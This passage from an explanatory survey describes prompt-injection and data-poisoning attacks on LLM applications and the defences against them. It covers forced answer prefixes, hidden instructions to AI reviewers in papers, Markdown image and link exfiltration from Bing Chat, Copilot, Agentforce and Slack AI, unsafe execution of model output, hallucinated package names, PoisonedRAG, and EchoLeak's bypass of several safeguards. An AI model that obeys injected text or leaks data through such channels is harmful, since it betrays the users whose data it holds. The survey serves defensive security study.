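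This attack tells the model to begin its answer with certain words, whereas earlier attacks of this kind described what the attacker wanted and relied on the model to choose that over the user's request. If the answer opens by announcing a person's health condition, the most natural continuation is to name the condition, and the model can still answer the user's question afterwards. A second model rewrote the instruction after each failure, with up to 1,600 attempts per document.

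The new method extracted the private detail in 90% of the 100 test cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and in 99% with both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Older methods succeeded in 0 or 1%. When the goal was an exact tool call instead, the new method succeeded in 47% of cases with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and in 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These rates count a document as a success if any attempt on it worked, so a single try would succeed less often. An attacker who can't test against the victim's own question and document also does worse. When the researchers moved finished tool-call injections to a different document and question, the success rate fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A disclosed detail appears in the answer, so it helps the attacker only if they can see that answer.

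Successful attacks usually used a line of text that was easy to see. When the lettering was close to the colour of the page, tool-call attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no longer worked, but those on Gemini 3.1 Pro still worked in 77% of cases. A document that looks clean to its reader can therefore still steer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Attackers can hide an attack much better in sound. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *AudioHijack*, an attack in which the user asks a voice assistant to do something with a recording, such as transcribe a meeting. The attacker has altered the recording beforehand but doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacker uses the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate small changes to the sound that make the model produce the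 attacker's instruction in its own response, even though nobody in the recording speaks an instruction. The model then acts on that instruction as if the user had given it.

The researchers made the changes to the recordings sound like the natural echo of a room so that listeners would not notice them. A filter that checks a transcript of the speech would probably miss them too. Across 13 models, average success rates ranged from 79 to 96% on user requests that had not been used to develop the attack. The altered recordings also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorized actions, including emailing a user's information to the attacker.

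Needing the weights limits attackers, but several companies publish the weights of their audio models or of closely related models. The restriction has mattered more for images. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried three methods that use openly available models to calculate changes to an image, and these succeeded against commercial models in 0 to 10% of cases.

### Instructions to AI reviewers

Many people with a reason to inject text into a document are not criminals. Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review submitted papers, and some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot, often against the rules. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 papers on the preprint site arXiv, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions to such chatbots.

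Lin searched again and found 18 papers with hidden instructions. Ten contained instructions for the model to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. The authors had hidden the instructions using white text and tiny fonts. Lin treats 18 as a minimum because authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly. Near-identical wording suggests that they copied the instructions from one another.

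It is unclear whether the hidden text helped them. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, and *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that wording tuned against a stand-in reviewer raised scores more reliably. But in Lin's own test, the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

According to The Decoder (2025), a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. Lin rejects that defence because a trap for lazy reviewers could ask for something neutral or absurd, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected it in a 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025). ICML called the practice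 misconduct even though reviewers were forbidden to use LLMs, just as bribing a reviewer is misconduct even though reviewers may not accept bribes.

ICML (2026) banned prompt injection by authors for its 2026 conference, except for text that merely detects AI use, and announced that it would scan for violations. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers then picked two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and added a hidden instruction, invisible to a human reader, to include both in the review. An innocent reviewer had less than a one in ten billion chance of being assigned any given pair.

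The conference found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. After people checked each case by hand, the conference removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer had broken the rule. These numbers cover only reviewers who left the phrases in.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, adopted the method later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a side effect. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted his assigned PDFs into Word files, which made some of the hidden text visible. He initially flagged and rejected the first paper because he blamed its authors for the hidden text, but withdrew the flag when he found the same kind of text in another paper.

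### Summaries and reviews in 2026

The ICML check also produced a recent figure for models that only read a file and write about it. Shortly before the submission deadline, Agarwal and colleagues found that most leading models included the phrases more than 80% of the time. They add that the result may depend on how a model reads the PDF, which makes sense, since a model that works from an image of the page could miss text that a person can't see.

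In the test by Ye and colleagues, most models almost never obeyed the fake user command, which was to upload secrets. ICML's instruction was only to include two harmless phrases in a review that the user had requested anyway. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions probably doesn't make it refuse a request that looks like a formatting rule. Lin's failed test fits this explanation, because its hidden text contradicted the user's request.

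An attack's success may also depend on whether the application labels the text as a user message or a tool result. Chen, Tsai and colleagues sent their images as part of the user's message. They expect the attack to weaken if the image arrives as a tool result, but they didn't test this. A PDF that a reviewer uploads to a chatbot probably also counts as part of the user's message. An assistant that fetches mail or web pages may therefore resist attacks better than the ICML figure suggests, if its developer labels the fetched text correctly.

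## What the application does with the model's output, from 2023

Injected text can do little harm until a sink, such as a browser, a database or a command shell, acts on the model's output. Starting in 2023, researchers published attacks that relied on these sinks as much as on the model.

### Private data in the address of a picture

Chat applications usually let the model format its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to produce headings, links and pictures. An assistant can leak private data by including it in the web address of a picture on an attacker's server. When the application tries to load the picture, the server logs the address, and the attacker can read the data there even if the picture doesn't exist.

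Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, credits Roman Samoilenko with showing this in April 2023, using a picture one pixel in size. The same month Rehberger reported a version to Microsoft that needed only a web page. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, describes it:

1. The attacker places text on a web page, for instance in a comment or an advertisement.
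2. A user opens the page and starts a conversation with Bing Chat, which reads the page.
3. The injected text, laid out to resemble a system message, tells the model to wait for two turns of conversation. The model must then write a picture whose address contains a short summary of the page and the conversation in Base64, along with any passwords on the page.
4. Two turns later the model writes the picture. Bing Chat's interface converts the Markdown into a web element, and the browser requests the address without a click from the user.
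5. The attacker decodes the address in the server log. In Rehberger's test it included a secret from further down the page.

The attack combined forged structure with exfiltration, and because of the delay, the leak happened well after the user had opened the page. Rehberger at first had the model assemble the address piece by piece, but later found that he could give it a ready-made address with a gap to fill in.

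Microsoft told him on 15 June 2023 that it had fixed the flaw. His earlier attacks no longer worked, at least partly because Microsoft had added a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains a site's pages may load content from. The policy listed four Bing addresses for images. The browser enforces the policy whether or not the model obeys an injection.

Other companies closed the same path in other ways. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Anthropic closed it within two weeks in July 2023 by making users click before Claude displayed a picture. OpenAI had known of the problem since early April, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* dates its first, imperfect fix to December. ChatGPT then checked whether each picture's address was safe before displaying it. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins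 Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found this odd because OpenAI could have blocked outside pictures altogether.

The flaw kept returning in new products because any chat interface that displays Markdown images and reads both private and untrusted text has it until someone restricts the images. When GitHub fixed it in Copilot Chat in June 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* (2024) listed five earlier cases, including Google Bard and Amazon Q.

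### Invisible characters in a link

With pictures blocked, Rehberger used links instead. In August 2024 he published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant sold to companies for their mail and documents. The attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, began with an email or shared document that the victim asked Copilot to summarise. The injected text made Copilot search for a different email without asking the user. In one demonstration, Copilot looked for messages containing login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service.

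The injected text then instructed Copilot to write the contents of that email into a link, using the invisible Tags characters from Unicode. Attackers had previously used these characters to hide instructions from people, but here the characters hid the stolen data. The user saw an ordinary-looking link and a reminder to click it for details. Clicking sent the whole address, including the invisible part, to Rehberger's server. The injected text included one worked example of the encoding to help Copilot, which would rarely need to write in that form.

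This attack is weaker than the one on Bing Chat because it works only if the user clicks the link. But the injection also controlled the text around the link, which came from the victim's own assistant.

Microsoft at first underestimated the problem. Rehberger reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the case a day later as low severity. The characters do little harm on their own, but in February he sent the complete attack chain, which stole sales figures, and Microsoft opened a new case. By July his attack no longer worked. Microsoft didn't explain its fix, though Rehberger noticed that Copilot had stopped displaying links.

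### A trusted domain for five dollars

ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma reported to Salesforce in July 2025, also used pictures. Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for agents that work with those records. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, a public form where potential customers leave their details. Noma's researchers put the injection in the form's description field, and it took effect when an employee asked Agentforce about the new entry.

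The attacker's text, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *ForcedLeak*, was a numbered list of requests for the number of leads the company had, the colour that red and yellow make, the leads' email addresses, and finally an image whose URL contained those addresses. It contained no instruction to ignore anything. Agentforce answered the list together with the employee's question.

Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped the browser from loading the picture, but one of the domains it allowed had expired, and Noma bought it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the domain cost $5 and that the vulnerability's severity score was 9.4 out of 10. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* points out that traffic to a domain Salesforce had marked as trusted would also have attracted little suspicion. Salesforce recovered the domain and began to block agents from sending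 output to addresses not on a trusted list.

A list of allowed domains protects data only if everyone who can receive data through those domains is trustworthy. Superhuman, an email product, allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on that domain and saves data sent in a web address, so an attacker only needed to create a form to collect data. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how one hostile email made the assistant submit content from dozens of other emails, including medical and legal messages, to such a form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a similar problem with an allowed Microsoft cloud domain on which anyone can rent a server.

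Microsoft's own list failed in the same way in 2026. Like Reprompt, SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Varonis disclosed in June, began with a crafted link. According to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, Copilot wrote a picture element containing search results, and the browser loaded it while the answer was still arriving, before Microsoft's filter could turn it into harmless text. The picture's address belonged to Bing's search-by-image service, which was on the list. Bing's server then sent a request containing the data to the attacker's address.

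A third Copilot flaw from Varonis that year, CoSnitch, also needed only one link. Microsoft patched it, and United Nations University reports that neither company found evidence of attacks before the patch. The absence of such evidence is typical of the leaks described here, which researchers found and demonstrated. These cases show that the channels worked but give little indication of how often criminals used them.

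### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (June 2025) explains that an attacker can steal data through an application that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and applies it to 14 affected products from April 2023 to February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Grok. The cases above also have all three features.

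| Product | Untrusted content | Private data | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Comment or advertisement on a page | Rest of the page and the conversation | Picture from any address |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | Email or shared document | The user's other mail and documents | Link that the user had to click |
| Agentforce | Entry in a public form | Email addresses of other leads | Picture from an expired domain |
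| Superhuman | Email | Dozens of other emails | Form on an allowed domain |

The rule fits partly by definition, because stealing data by injection requires injected text, data to steal and a way to send it out. It is more useful as a design test, since removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. The first two were hard to remove in Bing Chat and Superhuman because the assistant's purpose was to read both the untrusted text and the private data, which were on the same page in Bing Chat and in the same inbox in Superhuman.

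Companies have therefore mostly closed the channel that carries data out. Willison says that almost all the vendors on his list fixed their products promptly, usually this way, although OpenAI took eight months in 2023. The injection still works after such a fix. Rehberger notes that prompt injection remained possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so finding another channel would have made the whole attack possible again.

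"Outward channel" should also include links that a person has to click and less obvious features that load pictures. An audit that looked only for automatic requests would have missed Copilot's link in 2024, which could send data out only if someone clicked it. In August 2025 Rehberger got data out of the code editor Cursor by using diagrams, which can contain picture addresses.

Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions. That was fair for many products in mid-2025, but how easy it is depends on the model. The conditions identify agents from which data can be stolen, but they don't measure how likely an attempt is to succeed. They also don't cover harms other than theft. Even with no way to send data out, Agentforce could still have given the employee a false summary of the lead.

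### Output that runs as code

Some applications pass the model's output to a program that executes it. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems written in ordinary language. The model writes code to solve the problem, and the website runs the code and shows the user the result. A user who can get the model to write different code can run it on the website's server, for instance to encrypt a database or copy its contents.

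Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, compare flaws of this kind with classic website weaknesses. They argue that the weakness usually already exists in the database, browser or server, which would be just as vulnerable to hostile input from any other source, and that the model gives an outsider a way to reach it. They separate five kinds of attack that others had documented from three that they constructed by analogy.

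The documented attack on databases targeted chatbots that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The chatbot's database account had permission to read and change every table. A visitor who asked in plain English for everything in the table of users got it, because the model wrote a valid query. Sending the command and user-supplied values separately reliably prevents ordinary SQL injection, but it does not help here because the model writes the command. Injections also got past instructions telling the model to avoid dangerous commands. Restricting the account would work better, because the database can then block access to a table no matter who wrote the query.

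Attackers can also use the model to insert a script into a web page. In one case in DeepSeek's chat interface, the prompt contained a Base64-encoded script and an instruction to decode it and print only the result. The page ran the decoded text as code instead of displaying it, so the script could read the user's login token. To steal someone else's token, an attacker would still have to get the prompt into that person's session, perhaps through a document. The decades-old remedy is for the application to convert the characters that mark web code into harmless equivalents before displaying any output.

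Templates are a less familiar route for attacks. Many web applications generate pages from templates, and the template engine evaluates any expression between special brackets. One agent passed the model's whole answer to the engine as a template, so a prompt injection that made the model write such an expression could run commands on the server. If the developer had inserted the answer as a value into a fixed template, the engine would have printed the expression without evaluating it.

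Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a flaw involving shell commands, which go straight to the operating system. Snyk, a security company, found it in a tool for managing Amazon's cloud services. The tool connected to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking them to outside software. It was meant to run only Amazon's commands, but a semicolon in its input could start a second command of any kind. Outsiders usually can't reach such a tool directly because it often runs on a programmer's own computer. But text in a file that the programmer's assistant reads could make the model add the semicolon and the extra command to an otherwise ordinary tool call.

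In the fifth documented case, a shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. Order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an attacker hardly needed an injection. Anyone could ask for other customers' email and postal addresses, several orders at a time. This is an example of borrowed authority, because the chatbot used the shop's database access on a stranger's behalf. Checking that the order belonged to the person asking would have prevented it.

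Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested one of their own attacks on TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant they built with a deliberate flaw. Its only tool fetched any web address the model supplied. In five scenarios, attackers tried to make the assistant fetch administrative pages that only the server itself could open, including one that deleted users. In one scenario, an instruction hidden in a concert review claimed that the rules had changed to allow the address. The seven models tested differed substantially in how often they complied. The tool didn't check addresses, so the only protection in the version without a stricter system prompt was the model's refusal to request those pages.

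### Searches for unsafe output handling

Security catalogues now list this weakness separately. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) cites an entry for improper validation of generative AI output in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws. OWASP calls the weakness improper output handling and ranks it five places lower in its current list than in its 2025 list. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) connects OWASP's category to two older weaknesses, failure to encode output properly and unsafe conversion of stored data into program objects.

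Two projects searched real code for the flaw. LLMSmith, a tool that Tong Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, searched frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build LLM applications, for code paths that lead from a user's request, through the model, to a function that executes code. It then tried prompts to test whether an attacker could use those paths. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that the search found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, and that 11 of the flaws received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities.

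A flaw in a framework can affect every application that uses the flawed function. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives earlier results from the same research, when the researchers had found 13 flaws in six frameworks. They tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable. Attackers could run code on the servers of 16 and inject database commands into the other. The researchers had selected applications that looked likely to have the flaw, so the one-in-three rate can't be generalized to all LLM applications.

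In a wider 2026 study, He and colleagues collected 4,772 Python projects from GitHub, each with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), a connection to a language model and a potentially dangerous function. Their tool, TaintP2X, treats all model output as untrusted and traces it through the program to any of 236 functions that run code, open files, query databases or send requests. A language model then reviews each path and discards those where no outsider could influence the prompt or where the program cleans the output properly.

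The tool found 101 paths in 75 projects. In 74 of the paths, the model's output could run as code or as a command. Another 15 involved reading or writing files, nine involved web requests, two involved email and one involved a database. The 75 projects are under 2% of those examined, even though the selection favoured vulnerable ones. The true share could be higher, because the tool found only 27 of 35 known flaws in a separate test.

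It could also be lower. He and colleagues reported 40 of the paths to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time of publication. Open-source maintainers often don't answer such reports, so a lack of reply doesn't mean a path is harmless. But the paper reports 36 false alarms against 78 genuine findings for the complete tool and doesn't explain how those figures relate to the 101 paths, so the safest number to use is the seven confirmed flaws.

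Two of the flaws were in tools that did check the model's output. A component for ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, searched model-written Python code for forbidden functions before running it. The researchers got the model to use a file function that wasn't on the list, and created a file on the host computer. Gpt-engineer, a tool that edits code, tried to limit the model to one folder by checking how the file's path began. But a path can begin in that folder and lead outside it, and the tool didn't check where the path led before writing. In both cases, controlling the resulting action, such as by running the code in an isolated environment, would have been more reliable than checking the text.

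### An email that ran as code

Manus is a general-purpose agent that can read a user's Gmail and run code on a server. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports on a 2026 test by the security company Salt Labs. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction, but Manus recognised it as malicious and told the user.

They then tried disguising the program in the email by encoding it. Base64 failed, but JSFuck, which can write any JavaScript program with only six punctuation characters, worked. Manus ran the encoded text, apparently to find out what it meant, so the program executed on Manus's server before Manus warned the user.

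In this attack, Manus treated the email's text as data to decode, not as orders from its user. That was reasonable for an unreadable message, but Manus decoded the text by executing it. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could make the same mistake.

Salt Labs ran only a harmless basic statement, so its test showed that an outsider's code could run but not what that code could have stolen, which depends on what the server can reach. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier attack on Manus, in which an injection made the agent open its own development server to the internet and send the attacker the password. Salt Labs reported the new flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

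Agents that control a browser have a similar sink. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack chain in which hidden text in an email made Anthropic's browser agent run JavaScript, and the attacker then took over the user's accounts on several services.

### Package names that models invent

Programmers install packages, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries where anyone can publish under any unused name. Code written by a model sometimes imports a package that doesn't exist but has a plausible name. An attacker can register that name and upload malicious code. The next programmer who follows the model's advice installs that code, and so does an agent that installs packages by itself.

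Even without prompt injection, models can recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker only has to ask models ordinary programming questions, note which missing packages they recommend, and register those names. The hostile content enters after the model has finished writing, when the installer looks up the name.

The attack depends on models inventing the same package name more than once. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested this in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) by having 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, the share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available models. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, and in 43% of cases the same name came back every time. Newer models may invent fewer names, but an attacker needs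 only a few that recur.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, had meanwhile registered one of these names, huggingface-cli, with an empty package. In 2024 he reported that it had received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and that the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's public projects included the package.

Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect an application once an attacker has registered the name. Salesforce's expired domain had the same weakness because it stayed on the list after its owner changed. It is safer to install only packages that a person or company has already reviewed, though this gives up some of the convenience people use coding assistants for.

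## Search indexes and shared document stores, from 2024

By 2024 many companies had connected a model to a searchable collection of their own messages and files, and some public chatbots answered from copies of Wikipedia. An attacker can plant text in such a collection, where it can remain until someone asks a question that retrieves it. Registering a package name that models tend to invent works similarly, because the attacker puts something where other people's software will later look for it.

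### How a search chooses passages

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, called chunks, which may be as short as a sentence or two. A model called an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give texts on the same subject similar vectors. The vectors go into an index.

When Nora asks for the surveyor's bank details, an encoder also turns her question into a vector. The program ranks the chunks by how similar their vectors are to the question's and adds the top $k$ to the context. The developer chooses $k$, often five. Some products also use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the top chunks and reorders them. The language model then answers from the chunks that remain.

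This ranking depends on how well a chunk matches the question, not on who wrote it or whether it is true, so an attacker who can guess the question can write a chunk that matches it almost perfectly. For the attack to work, the chunk must also change the answer, and text can easily meet only one of these two requirements.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, stated both requirements formally. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the document store, and let $f_Q$ and $f_T$ be the encoders for questions and texts. For a question $Q$, the search returns $\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D})$, the $k$ texts $T$ with the highest similarity between $f_Q(Q)$ and $f_T(T)$. The attacker picks a question $Q$ and a false answer $R$, then adds a set of texts $\Gamma$ to the store. Each poisoned text $P$ should meet two conditions:

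- **Retrieval:** $P \in \mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$, so $P$ is among the top $k$ texts for the question.
- **Generation:** $\mathrm{LLM}(Q;\{P\}) = R$, so the model gives the false answer when $P$ is the only text it receives.

The attacker can test the generation condition in advance with any capable model. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, because in real use the model may read $P$ alongside texts that contradict it.

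A text written only to match the question may not support the false answer, so the researchers built each text from two parts, $P = S \oplus I$. They had GPT-4 write $I$, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, and tried again if the passage failed the generation test. This took about two attempts on average. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the passage reports that Tim Cook has left Apple to become its chief executive. An attacker who knows nothing about the encoders uses the question itself as $S$, since no text is more similar to the question. An attacker who has the encoders can instead adjust $S$ word by word to maximise the similarity.

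The main test used Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The researchers added five texts per question, or about one for every 536,000 passages in the store. When the attacker had no knowledge of the encoders, the attack produced the chosen false answer for 97% of the questions with either Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4. On two other question sets, the rates with PaLM 2 were 99% and 91%. With a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rate on the Natural Questions targets was 95%.

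The attack could succeed with a tiny percentage of the passages because the search returned only five texts to the model, and on average 96% of them were the attacker's. The millions of passages that the search didn't return were irrelevant. When the search returned more than five texts, genuine ones filled the extra places and the success rate fell.

Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. The question alone filled every place in the results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false passage alone filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. The attack worked less often against an agent that could run several searches before answering, succeeding 52 to 72% of the time across the three question sets.

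### Tests with fuller stores and better search

Later studies repeated the attack under other conditions and got very different results. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and varied the number of correct texts in the store. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added chunking and a reranker, which the earlier tests had left out. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, measured as the share of target questions that received the attacker's answer.

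| Test | Conditions | PoisonedRAG | Newer attack described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2, original store | 97% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, original store | 62% | 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Some extra correct texts | 11% | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Many extra correct texts | 3% | 20% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o, no chunking or reranker | 88% | 93% |
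| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o, chunking and reranker | 13% | 92% |

To explain the effect of the extra texts, Zhang and colleagues counted how many correct texts the search returned without an attack. In the original store, the top five results for most questions included only one correct text, which left room for poisoned texts. In the expanded stores, the top five included more correct texts that the model could rely on. This suggests that well-documented facts are fairly safe. The surveyor's bank details probably appear in only one or two of Nora's emails, so her case is closer to the original store than to the expanded ones.

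The newer attack in the rows from Zhang and colleagues is a version of CorruptRAG, which *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced for an attacker who can add only one text per question. The attack lost less of its effect in the expanded stores because each text has more influence on the answer.

With reranking, PoisonedRAG dropped from 88% to 13%. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to chunking, which can split a poisoned text so that no single piece contains the whole message, and to the reranker, which ranks passages that answer the question coherently above those that merely have similar vectors. The size of the drop is still surprising, because a PoisonedRAG text of the original length would fit into all but the smallest chunks they used, and it answers the question directly. It would be worth having another group repeat the test before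 developers rely on reranking for protection.

The protection didn't last once the attacker took the search pipeline into account. Nie and colleagues wrote texts in which every piece makes sense on its own, then tuned them against a reranker similar to the target's. This attack, the newer one in their two rows of the table, succeeded 92% of the time with GPT-4o despite chunking and a reranker. It requires more skill and information than PoisonedRAG, including either an openly available model that resembles the victim's reranker or access to that reranker's scores.

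In a smaller test, *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) combined vector search with keyword search on 67,941 documents from a security forum. The attack needed the search to return two planted documents together, and the attacker had tuned their wording to score well in vector search. Vector search alone returned the pair in 38% of 50 attacks. The combined search never did, though with only 50 attacks the true rate could still be a few per cent. The combined search also looks less promising against PoisonedRAG, whose texts begin with the question and therefore contain its keywords.

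### Planted facts

PoisonedRAG is the clearest example of planted facts. The model answers from the retrieved texts, as the developer intended, but the answer is wrong because one of those texts is wrong. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would give Nora the false account number.

A filter that looks for instructions finds nothing in these passages. The one about Tim Cook contains no commands, mentions of an AI or odd characters, and reads like a short news item. Zou and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Garbled attack strings score high, but GPT-4 wrote these passages, and they were as fluent as the genuine ones. Rephrasing the user's question before the search helped only a little, lowering the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.

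Whether planted facts or planted instructions work better can depend on the defence. Zhang and colleagues also planted texts that simply told the model which answer to give to a certain question. With no defence in place, these instructions worked 94% of the time, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG's planted facts. With InstructRAG, which has the model reason about the retrieved texts before it answers, the instructions worked 41% of the time and the planted facts 57%.

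TrustRAG did much better in the same benchmark. It groups similar passages to find suspicious clusters, then resolves contradictions between the remaining passages. Five texts written to support the same false answer are easy to spot as a group. TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5%, although the system then answered only 68% of the questions correctly. But the attack that Nie and colleagues had tuned to the search pipeline still succeeded 69% of the time against TrustRAG with GPT-4o.

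None of these methods can establish whether a statement is true, but a company can check who added it, when, and whether anyone approved the change, as it would for any other important record. This works for a staff handbook but not for a mailbox, which is meant to accept text from strangers.

It is hard to say how often attackers plant falsehoods in document stores. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a collection of attacks on companies' AI systems, lists research demonstrations under this heading but no real incidents. Some attacks may go unnoticed because the wrong answers they cause look like ordinary model mistakes. The experiments also assume the attacker knows the question almost word for word. Zhang and colleagues found the attacks less effective in longer conversations, where the application rewrites each question using what the user said earlier.

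### Outsiders' text in a company index

A company's search assistant usually searches one index of mail, calendars, chat messages and shared files, and outsiders can add content to several of these. Anyone can send an email or a calendar invitation, and a client or contractor may be able to edit a shared document. The same index holds salary lists, contracts and passwords that only staff may read.

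Access rules normally prevent an outsider from searching the index, but an attacker can rely on an employee's search instead. When the employee asks a question, the program returns whatever that employee may read, including both the outsider's email and the confidential file. Both pass the permission check and enter the same context. If the model follows an instruction in the email, the attacker is using the employee's permission to read the file.

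This risk doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that preventing a model from memorising private data doesn't stop a search from returning that data.

An early example was Slack's assistant, Slack AI, which answers questions by searching the messages a user can see. The security company PromptArmor published an attack on it on 20 August 2024. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) explains a version in which the victim has access to a secret key in a private channel. The attacker posts an instruction in a public channel, which is open to everyone in the company's Slack workspace. When the victim asks Slack AI about the key, the search finds both the key and the instruction. The assistant then displays a link whose address contains the key, and clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

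PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* shows that the victim did not need to have joined the attacker's channel, because Slack AI searched public channels whether or not the user belonged to them. Slack considered this intended behaviour, according to Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection*. The design makes sense for a search tool, since people often look for answers in channels they don't follow, but it also let an attacker post in a channel that nobody read and still reach everyone's assistant.

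The attacker needed an account in the workspace, which limited the attack to insiders and people who had taken over an account. That limit weakened on 14 August, when, according to PromptArmor, Slack AI also began reading uploaded documents and files from Google Drive. An employee could then bring in the hostile text by uploading a file from somebody else. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor's post.

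### EchoLeak

The Slack attack required the attacker to have an account and the victim to click a link. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, required neither. The attacker sent one email from outside the victim's company, and Copilot leaked the data when the victim later used it for ordinary work.

Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past them, and each failed for a different reason.

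| Step | What happened | Safeguard in place | Why it did not stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | An outsider emailed instructions to an employee | A classifier that screens text for prompt injection | The wording did not trigger it |
| Retrieval | Copilot's search returned the email while the employee was using it | The employee's access permissions | The employee was allowed to read the email and the private data |
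| Output | Copilot put private data into the address of a picture | A filter that removed outside links from answers | It missed an alternative way of writing links |
| Outward request | The employee's screen loaded the picture automatically | A list of domains from which pictures could load | A Microsoft Teams service on the list passed the request on |

The classifier had to rely on the email's wording, so the attacker needed to find wording it accepted. Keyword filters have the same weakness, though a trained classifier is harder to get around. An attacker can take time preparing the email and needs only one version that works.

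The safeguards worked as designed at the retrieval step. The email was in the employee's own mailbox, and the employee was allowed to read the other documents. But the permission system was built to decide who may read a file, and it had no rule about which files may influence what happens to other files. Such a rule became necessary once Copilot read the email and the documents in a single context.

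Copilot's link filter failed because it missed one way of writing links in Markdown. It removed web addresses placed directly after a link's text, but not those given elsewhere in the document and referred to by a short label after the text. Browsers show both forms the same way. A filter that ran after the application had converted the Markdown into a finished page would have had only one form to handle.

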